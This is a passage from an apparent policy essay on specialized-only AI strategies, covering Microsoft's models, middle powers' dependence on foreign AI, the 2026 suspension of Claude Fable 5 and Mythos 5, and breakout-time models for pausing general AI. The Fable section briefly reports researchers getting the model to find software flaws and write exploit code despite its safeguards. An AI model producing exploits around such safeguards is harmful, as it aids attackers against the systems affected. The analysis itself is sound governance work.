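|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | MAI-1-preview | General | Trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips; ranked 13th for text on the LMArena leaderboard |
| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | General | Reasoning model; human judges preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| June 2026 | MAI-Code-1-Flash and models for images, speech and transcription | Specialized | Microsoft builds them into products such as GitHub Copilot and PowerPoint |
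| October 2026 | MAI-Base-2 | General | 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time |
| November 2026 | MAI Code 2, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, MAI Image 2.7 and others | Specialized | Microsoft sells them mainly on price |

The figures for the first model come from Dataconomy (2025), and those for the June models from Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*.

Microsoft's programme does include specialized AI. Microsoft lets companies train its models further on their own work, and Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) reports that a version tuned for Excel is comparable to GPT-5.4 and up to ten times as efficient, a figure it projects from published prices. Microsoft is also developing a health model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, from the clinic's anonymized records. The clinic will own the model. Suleyman promises performance that general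 systems "simply cannot match", but Microsoft had published no results when he wrote this.

In GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, says that using a narrower model is "just a no-brainer" if it can do the same work at a fraction of the cost. His team is also building general models. When GeekWire asked him about AGI, he replied that he did not understand what it meant, but a company can say that sincerely and still build AGI.

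MAI-Base-2 is the clearest evidence that Microsoft has not restrained itself. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* ("Microsoft strengthens its AI models with MAI-Base-2") reports that Microsoft trained it on 16,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips for 38 days and will build its next generation of models on it. That much chip time implies well over 10^24 operations, the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Suleyman told employees that the model outperformed the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the computation, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) ("Microsoft AI head: in-house model MAI-Base-2 outperforms OpenAI's equivalent with a quarter of the computing power"). OpenAI had by then announced the stronger GPT-6 Astra, so Microsoft was still slightly behind.

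Jungco (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO* that Suleyman describes the separate models for speech, images, code and reasoning as building blocks for superintelligence. Specialized products and general AI are therefore part of the same project at Microsoft. The company builds new products on the general model, and sales of those products help pay for the next general model.

In November 2026 Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, a year after he defended pursuing it. M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, points out that Microsoft was still racing to build frontier AI. Microsoft would have lost less than most companies by slowing its own work, because it would still have had general models to sell. A later amendment to its partnership with OpenAI lets it keep a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one.

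Microsoft's record supports the view that specialized models can be good business. It also suggests that a contract restrains a company only while the contract lasts. Microsoft had never chosen its limits, so it had no reason to keep them once OpenAI agreed to lift them.

### When a specialized-only commitment can last

A specialist is safest when it sells a result that requires work in the physical world. Isomorphic and Waymo could lose their technical lead to a general model and still have drugs or a taxi service to sell. A firm that sells translations or legal answers may lose its business if a general model overtakes it. It needs either data that general developers can't obtain or enough customers to keep its price well below theirs, and it must keep that advantage as general models become better and cheaper.

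The firm must also decide whether to use other companies' general models. If it refuses them even for writing software, its costs will probably be higher than its competitors'. If it accepts them, it can still keep its promise not to build general AI, but a supplier may later enter its market. The firm would be wise to use several suppliers and keep its data from them.

Money is the other requirement. A specialist in a modest market can earn a steady profit, but investors who paid for rapid growth will want it to expand beyond that market, as DeepL has done. The commitment is more stable if the owners knew about it when they invested, and if managers can't drop it without the owners' consent. A foundation or a group of customers might accept these terms more readily than a venture fund. Drug development and robotaxis need so much capital that few firms could raise it on these terms.

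These conditions favour firms that were never likely to build general AI. Such firms give up little by holding back, but their restraint also reduces risk very little, because they had almost no chance of building it first. For a leading developer, the amounts that specialized firms have raised are discouraging. Isomorphic's $2.7 billion, raised over two rounds, is about a thirtieth of what Anthropic raised in its stock market debut, and Waymo's $16 billion is a fifth. A frontier company that switched to specialized AI could perhaps survive as a much smaller business, but its current investors would have to accept an enormous loss.

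## Middle powers that build applied AI on foreign general models

Most states, like most firms, could not build leading general AI, so they lose little by declining to try. A middle power is a state with substantial economic and technical capacity but no frontier developer able to match the American or Chinese leaders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines the term more strictly, as a state that has no frontier developer at all but whose market or rules give it some influence over how companies deploy their models there.

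A middle power removes very little risk by declining to compete to build general AI. Its withdrawal changes total risk by p × (a − r), where p is its chance of building general AI first, a is the probability that its AI would cause a catastrophe, and r is the average of that probability for everyone else. If p is 0.01, a is 0.3 and r is 0.17, withdrawing lowers total risk by 0.0013, or about an eighth of a percentage point. Whether the state can rely on general models that other countries control matters much more to it.

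### Three national strategies

The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 puts about €1 billion behind the use of AI in ten industries and the public sector, from drug development to farming. It encourages organizations to consider AI whenever they make a strategic decision. The strategy also includes an initiative to bring Europe's leading developers together to work on frontier AI, so it is not a specialized-only policy, though its emphasis on uses somewhat resembles one. The EU does not object in principle to general AI. Its companies lag behind the American leaders mainly because they have much less money and computing power.

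India comes closer to holding back from general AI, because of cost. The finance ministry's Economic Survey of January 2026 favoured small models for particular uses over frontier-scale ones, which need more capital and computing power than India can easily supply. But another part of the government, the IndiaAI Mission, helps fund general models by offering developers chips at subsidized prices. Sarvam, one of the companies it supports, released a general language model in February 2026 with 105 billion parameters, about 1/27 as many as Microsoft's MAI-Base-2.

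South Korea is pursuing general AI itself. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build domestic general models and set a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Naver, the country's biggest internet company, dropped out of the competition in January 2026, partly because its model contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

All three governments would presumably welcome a leading general model of their own if they could afford one. Their strategies are therefore poor evidence that a state can be content without general AI, but they show what a state without its own general model has to depend on.

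### Four layers of dependence

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses an assistant that a French company built on Claude. The hospital depends on foreign chips, probably on a foreign cloud company, and on Anthropic, which can change the model or withdraw permission to use it. A program that reads mammograms on the hospital's own computers depends only on the foreign chips.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. A government that stops chip exports can't take back the chips a country already has, so the damage builds up slowly. In November 2026 the American government tightened its chip export rules again. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil would have to apply for American export licences. The main target was China, whose companies had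 been renting advanced chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

The same rule extends American influence to the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop people from getting round chip controls by using computers in third countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as putting much more scrutiny on sales to third-party data centres. A Malaysian company that owns its building and every chip in it may still have to satisfy the US government about its customers before it can buy more chips. A business that rents from an American cloud company is more exposed, because the provider can end the service at once.

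Access to a model can also end within hours. The developer of a rented model can improve it, restrict what it will do, or retire it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will move towards a system that gives different countries different versions of the same model. Downloading a model prevents unwanted changes, but the model won't improve unless its developer releases a new version.

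### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic made Fable available to everyone with strong safeguards, but gave Mythos, which had fewer, only to selected partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The government took the problem more seriously. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, an unnamed White House official said the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours before turning to export controls.

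The order was a letter from the Commerce Department. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreigner access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

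The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from all countries. It also questions whether using a model counts as an export, since the user gets answers but never receives the weights. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Courts are unlikely to be much help to a foreign customer who needs a model back within days.

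On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 was to stay limited to approved American organizations.

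Fable was slightly worse for some users when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. When the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Like most American customers, foreign customers had no say in this change.

### What foreign users lost

Most foreign users lost fairly little, because they had used Fable for only three days, went without it for less than three weeks, and could still use Anthropic's other models. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes Al Carns, a British MP and former minister, who complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Since the model was only three days old, any pilot can't have progressed very far.

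Foreign cyber defenders lost more than American ones when Mythos was recalled. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many close American allies were already relying on Mythos for their cyber defence. On 30 June, four days after American organizations had regained access, Anthropic's international partners were still waiting for theirs.

The EU's case is less clear. The British think tank Chatham House writes in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. But an official at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had said in early June that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*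 adds that the two sides were still discussing how to make access secure. The order therefore put an offer in doubt but did not interrupt any work. ENISA was still due to meet Anthropic the following week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*.

Many European politicians said that the United States had used a "kill switch" against Europe. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble who himself criticized the order, rejects this. He thinks the government wanted the models offline for everybody and used export controls because no other legal tool was as quick. Export controls naturally refer to foreigners, and Americans lost Fable for just as long as Europeans did. His explanation seems right for the first two weeks. From 26 June, however, some American organizations could use Mythos 5 while their foreign counterparts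 could not, which is much closer to what the politicians feared. Christakis also thinks nationality is a strange test of danger, because the order shut out French defenders of vital infrastructure but did not cover American criminals.

The greatest loss was probably confidence in American suppliers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreign customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be a mistake for Canada not to diversify. Alex Stamos, security chief at the American company Corridor, said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models.

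Foreign customers had reason to expect more interruptions. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In August the government reportedly completed a framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It was also unclear who could join the government's "trusted partner" programme for early access, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

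A middle power could probably cope with interruptions like the one in June if its companies can switch to an older model. It would have more trouble if a hostile government withheld the newest models for years, or if its defences depended on capabilities found only in those models. The American government has already shared information unevenly. Britain learned of the December cryptography findings through classified channels, while most countries got a public warning.

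### China's draft export controls

Chinese open-weight models are the obvious alternative. According to an article in Lawfare, they account for roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In late 2024 they had less than 2 percent of all traffic there. The first figure covers only the top models, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI users, but the growth is too large for either fact to explain.

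On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already published through open-source releases or papers. Future open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

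A country that has downloaded a Chinese model could therefore keep it, but could no longer assume that the next version would be available. Simplified licensing may be a formality, because China gains influence when foreigners use its models. But it would make it easier for the government to hold back a release during a dispute, or once Chinese models became good enough to be worth keeping at home.

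The draft restricts a different activity from the American order. It covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas but not foreigners who use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Brazilian bank could continue to use a model hosted in China, but a Chinese company might need a licence to install the same model in São Paulo. This could make it harder for the bank to use the model while keeping its data in Brazil.

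### Ways to reduce the dependence

In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) offer middle powers four options: specialize in one part of the AI supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several suppliers. Specializing in this sense, for example by making chip equipment, is unrelated to avoiding general AI. They consider complete independence unreachable. The main proposals each address only some layers of the supply chain.

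| Response | What it makes more secure | What stays in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight models at home | Use of models already downloaded | Chips and future releases |
| Pooled computing | Data centres | Chips, and models unless the members train their own |
| A jointly built frontier model | Model access and updates | Most chips |
| Bargaining with indispensable supplies | Terms of access to all four layers | Everything, if the bargain fails |

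Open-weight models are the cheapest protection. A company that had one ready in June could have kept working if it lost Claude altogether, though with a model some months behind the frontier. Such a model is good enough for most office work and many applied products, but less satisfactory in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model.

The EU's main plan for pooled computing is a set of "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, and that its wider goal, technological sovereignty, would need at least €500 billion (Xinhua, 2026). The €30 billion is less than half of what Anthropic raised in its stock market debut. The gigafactories would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies, but they would still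 need advanced chips, most of them probably from Nvidia. The EU's special envoy for industrial AI has proposed a much larger expansion that would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030 (EUbusiness, 2026).

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that middle powers make binding commitments to buy AI from one another's companies. Guaranteed sales would help these companies borrow money, and serving customers would give them data to improve their products. This would suit specialized developers, which often have a good product but a small home market.

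Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes about middle powers, thinks allied democracies should build their own frontier models. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, according to a summary by Tom Reed. Leicht had earlier argued for importing frontier AI in "Import Imperatives", an essay on his blog *Threading the Needle*. His later essay "Moonshot" responded to the Fable controls. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls "Moonshot" the best thing written on the subject but worries that it could become an argument for doing nothing, since Leicht dismisses anything less ambitious as self-deception and few governments seem ready to pay for the full plan.

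Leicht's project is the opposite of a specialized-only policy. It would protect its members from a repeat of the events of June 2026, but it would also add a competitor to the race, which raises the danger in several of the race models. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, advises middle powers against frontier development because he thinks they would find it very hard to catch up with the United States.

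Davidson would rather middle powers secure access to American models and build up industries that powerful AI will need, such as factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors. Some already supply products that can't easily be replaced. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japanese companies dominate the supply of several chipmaking chemicals.

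This leverage is real but hard to use. ASML's machines contain American parts, so the US government already has a say in who may buy them. A country that cut off supplies would also hurt its own exporters and delay the chips it wanted for itself. Countries can also lose a strong position through inattention. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind for over $500 million as a major strategic loss for Britain, although people in Britain saw it at the time as a vote of confidence.

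So far, governments seem more inclined to use their supplies to stay close to Washington than to pressure it. In November 2026, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*.

### Whether middle powers can change the race

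In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the AI safety organizations Conjecture and ControlAI argue that access to AI will overwhelmingly determine which states prevail. Their argument concerns superintelligence rather than general AI. They expect that once the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow, until it has a decisive strategic advantage. In their view, middle powers cannot seriously compete, and none of them can make a superpower stop. Each is left to make what the organizations call a "Vassal's Wager", allying itself with a superpower and hoping that its protector will still respect its sovereignty after winning.

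The wager does not reduce the risk that the winner loses control of its AI and everyone dies. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* therefore concludes that most middle powers should act together to deter anyone from building superintelligence, even if the superpowers refuse to cooperate at first.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the proposal for its honesty about what success would take, which on his reading includes threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He thinks no American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because the issue is too strategically important and defying foreign pressure is too popular at home. He also thinks middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier developers through domestic regulation had at most a marginal effect and are now counterproductive.

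Leicht is probably right about sabotage. A government that wants AI in every hospital and factory is unlikely to threaten the data centres that provide it, and American leaders know this. His argument is weaker when applied to chip supplies. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan jointly restricted exports of equipment, materials, memory and finished chips, they would slow every frontier developer without attacking anybody, including the Chinese developers that still depend on foreign technology. But each of these countries relies on the United States for its security, and Taiwan could hardly risk a quarrel with it.

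Middle powers would have more influence if the United States and China were already considering an agreement. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues puts those two countries in charge of an executive council but allows for adding states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, for example, could offer to make the treaty easier to verify by tracking every chipmaking machine it sells. Davidson suggests a less ambitious use of leverage. Middle powers would accept that somebody will build superintelligence and bargain for guarantees that it would refuse to help crush them. To hold the United States to such a deal, he mentions the idea of putting its data centres where others could easily attack them.

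A middle power's own restraint adds little to these threats and offers, but it could make the motives behind them more believable. If the EU called for a halt while spending €500 billion to catch up, American officials would suspect it only wanted time to close the gap. They would have less reason to suspect a country that built only specialized systems, although they might still conclude it was asking them to give up something it could not have built itself.

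## Keeping the capacity to build general AI later

A leading state or firm, unlike a country that could never have built leading general AI, could treat a specialized-only policy as reversible. It would build only specialized systems but keep a breakout capacity, meaning enough chips, staff, data and know-how to start building general AI quickly if a rival neared a dangerous lead. This capacity protects the actor only if it can return to general AI before its rival's lead becomes permanent.

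### What specialized work preserves

Chips transfer best from specialized to general AI, because the same cluster can train a protein model or a language model. But most specialized models need far less computation than a frontier model, and an owner with idle chips will be tempted to rent them out. A cluster also loses value if nobody enlarges it. The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a cluster that could train a frontier model in 3 months when its owner stopped pursuing general AI would need 15 months to train a new frontier model a year later.

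An actor that gave up its cluster would have to build another. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around 4 months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one at 12 months.

Specialized work preserves only some of the skills that staff need to build general AI. Engineers still learn to keep thousands of chips running, and a team that trains a coding model uses many of the methods that general models need. But they get no practice with the failures that appear only in the largest training runs, and people seldom write down everything they know about those failures. A team that left general AI in the summer of 2024 would also have missed reasoning models, which every leading developer was soon building.

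Nobody has measured how quickly this experience fades, but the American nuclear weapons programme has lost expertise that it later needed. In the 2000s it needed more Fogbank, a classified material it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had left. Relearning how to make Fogbank delayed the refurbishment of a warhead by about a year.

Stored text keeps most of its value as training data. However, developers now also train general models on large collections of practice tasks and learn from how customers use their products. A specialized firm would stop gathering most of these tasks and usage data. The weights of its last general model might be its most useful asset, since it could resume training from them.

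A state could pay for a reserve cluster and a small expert staff, much as it pays for an army in peacetime. A firm would have more trouble justifying to shareholders the cost of maintaining equipment for a product it had promised not to make.

### Calculating breakout time

Breakout time is how long a restrained actor would need to reach a stated level of general capability. One way to measure the distance it has to cover is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report, find that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. An actor whose last general model is 12 months behind is therefore

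12 / 3.6 = 3.3 doublings

behind, or a factor of about ten. If the best public model can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, the actor's old model can do tasks of about 2.7 hours.

The factor of ten is more reliable than the horizons in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that the doubling time never changes by more than 10 percent, which would put the factor between about 8 and 13. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also shows that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

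To turn the distance into a breakout time, suppose the actor needs s months to prepare and then advances k times as fast as the frontier has been moving. If it is L months behind, it reaches today's frontier in

s + L/k months

But its rivals keep moving. If they advance at m times the recent pace, the actor draws level with them only after

(L + ks)/(k − m) months

and never does if k is no larger than m. The table assumes that the actor can advance at twice the recent pace by copying methods that rivals have already found, and that it needs one month to prepare if it has kept its chips. Both numbers are guesses.

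| Situation | Months to reach today's frontier | Months to draw level with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Actor has kept its chips and is 12 months behind | 7 | 14 |
| It must first spend 4 months building a data centre | 10 | 20 |
| It starts from an open-weight model 4 months behind | 3 | 6 |
| It steals a rival's best weights | 0 | 2 |
| AI-driven research doubles the rivals' speed only | 7 | Never |
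| AI-driven research doubles everyone's speed | 4 | 8 |

Open weights shorten breakout time more than anything an actor could legally keep in storage. They also make it matter less that the actor's own models become outdated. But downloading or stealing a model does not teach an actor how to train the next one, so the last column is probably too optimistic in those two rows.

The rival can also advance by stealing AI technology. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think that if a developer soon trained an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, China could probably steal its training recipe and maybe its weights. A restrained state that relied on being ahead of China could then lose its lead very quickly.

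Faster AI-driven research is the greatest danger to the hedge. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, an actor 12 months behind would trail by a factor of about 100 rather than 10.

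Rivals would probably benefit more than a restrained actor from using AI to speed up research, because they could use their strongest unreleased models. The restrained actor would have to rely on its old model, open-weight models, or whatever models its rivals would rent to it.

More efficient algorithms make it much easier to reach a fixed level of capability later, but not to catch up with rivals. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that once took 90 days takes 30 days a year later on the same chips. Rivals get the same gains and use them for larger runs, so an actor with an unchanged cluster still falls further behind the frontier.

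The hedge works only if an actor's breakout time is shorter than the warning it gets. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. An actor that needed 7 months to reach today's frontier and could not see its rivals' unreleased models might then notice the danger too late.

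Other evidence suggests that progress is slower than these forecasts imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with OpenAI's and Google's own data on real research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, so it seems wrong to read a time horizon as a measure of what AI can do unsupervised. If Naam is right, an actor that restricts itself to specialized AI has more time, but it would be unwise to plan on that.

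### "Agreements Have a Clock"

The table above assumes that a follower advances at a constant speed. In practice, a follower that is far behind can learn a lot from the leader, and one that is close has little left to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this effect into a model of two countries. The follower's progress each month is

a + δG

where a is the progress it makes through its own research, G is its distance behind the leader and δ is the share of that distance it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, a follower whose own research keeps a constant speed catches up after

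ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. It slows as it approaches the leader's frozen position, so catching up takes 12 months instead of 6. Gan took the 6 and 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and derived the 81 percent from them, so none of these figures was measured.

A leader that stops alone in this example therefore has a year before its rival overtakes it. If it spends that year on safety research and then returns at full speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 percent to 29 percent. The benefit is this large only if whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. If the follower keeps building anyway, the chance falls only from 99 to 94 percent.

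Gan also calculates that the leader could stay in front by putting just under 1 percent of its computation into general AI research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. So little is enough because the follower's research is much slower. A state that ran such a small programme as a hedge would no longer be building only specialized AI, and it would have almost no time to respond near the end. The chance of catastrophe would still be 72 percent, most of it from the follower.

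Most of the paper is about an agreement under which both countries pause, and each has to be able to restart in time if the other secretly advances. Their stocks of chips keep growing even while both comply. Gan assumes that computation doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later in the pause advances faster than one that cheats at the start.

| Months into the pause | Months before a secret advance by the follower overtakes the leader |
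|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The leader appears as far ahead as ever during these two years, yet it loses more than half its time to respond.

Gan then asks how long the agreement can last. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, and 1.0 if its rival catches it and restarts. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay as long as

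2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p)

which means p has to be at least 0.32. Even rather unreliable monitoring can therefore deter cheating. But as the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to monitor each other more intensively to keep p at 0.32, and neither will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the cost Gan assumes, they reach that limit when the time to respond falls to 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of the pause.

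The date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computation as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the assumed monitoring cost.

The agreement lasts 18.9 months if the leader can restart immediately, but only until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and month 10.9 if it takes two. A state that let its breakout capacity decay would therefore make a mutual pause harder to sustain, as well as leaving itself exposed.

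The shrinking window gives a state that restrains itself alone a reason to set a date for reviewing the policy instead of waiting for a rival to catch up. The state also has to enlarge its reserve of chips to keep its own breakout time from growing. Gan's leader has an easier task than a specialized-only state because it restarts with all its old research skill. In one case, the leader still finishes first even though the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. A state whose best researchers had left could not count on finishing first.

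A more awkward problem is that rivals may not believe the state would return to general AI. In Gan's main example, restarting is worth 1.0 to a country whose rival has advanced, and waiting is worth 0.6. But if a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting, and its threat to restart is not credible until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. An actor that gave up general AI because it considered it too dangerous is in much the same position. Rivals have less reason to fear its breakout capacity the more strongly it believes in that danger.

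### What nuclear latency suggests

States have long hedged in a similar way with nuclear weapons. Nuclear latency is the capacity to build nuclear weapons without having built any, and breakout time in this field usually means the time a state needs to produce enough material for one bomb. In *Almost Nuclear* (2015), Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach counted 31 countries that had some capacity to enrich uranium or separate plutonium between 1939 and 2012, of which only 10 acquired weapons. They also found that other states were less likely to start military disputes with latent countries.

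Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), gives a more mixed picture, with evidence that latency strengthens deterrence and brings diplomatic influence but can also set off arms races and conflict. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) helps explain why. A latent state that wants concessions must convince others that it could build a bomb and that it won't if they meet its terms. As its programme advances, the threat becomes more believable and the promise less so. Volpe therefore thinks states bargain best with an intermediate capacity.

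Japan shows that other countries can tolerate nuclear latency. It has tonnes of separated plutonium and could probably build a weapon fairly quickly. China complains about this, but nobody has attacked Japanese plants. Japan also accepts international inspections and has American protection, so its latency may not be what keeps it safe.

Iraq and Iran fared worse. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had started operating, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret weapons programme. The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran then enriched much more uranium, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025. Rivals seem to have responded to their beliefs about each country's intentions as well as to its capacity.

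The AI hedge may protect its owner less than a nuclear hedge would. A few nuclear weapons can deter a state that has thousands, but a general model that is a year behind might offer little protection against a better one. Stored plutonium also remains useful for decades, while the capacity to build a competitive model decays unless its owner keeps investing. However, large computing clusters have many peaceful uses, so a rival has less reason to see one as proof of hostile plans than it would a stock of highly enriched uranium.

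### Whether readiness provokes a sprint

The main objection to keeping this capacity is that it undermines the restraint it is meant to make less risky. A state that dismantled its general AI programme would make its restraint credible by giving up something valuable. One that keeps a frontier-sized cluster and the weights of its last general model looks as if it is waiting for a better moment to resume. Its rival may then speed up its own work to secure a decisive lead before that happens.

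Suppose the state would need 3 months to notice a rival's sprint toward general AI and 7 more to return to the frontier. A rival that could gain a decisive lead within 10 months might try, while one that needed 18 would expect the state to respond in time. Cutting the return to 3 months would discourage any rival that needed more than 6. But a rival that had been racing only out of fear would have less reason to slow down with a competitor just 3 months from the frontier. The ability to return quickly therefore works better against an ambitious rival than a frightened one, and a government may not know which it faces.

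Hiding the reserve would not solve this. A secret capacity cannot deter anyone, and its discovery would confirm a rival's worst suspicions.

Inspection is a better answer. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips and banning clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. A restrained state could invite inspectors without waiting for a treaty. They could verify that its reserve cluster was not currently training a general model, and expelling them would warn rivals that this might change. But inspectors could not tell what the next government would do with the chips.

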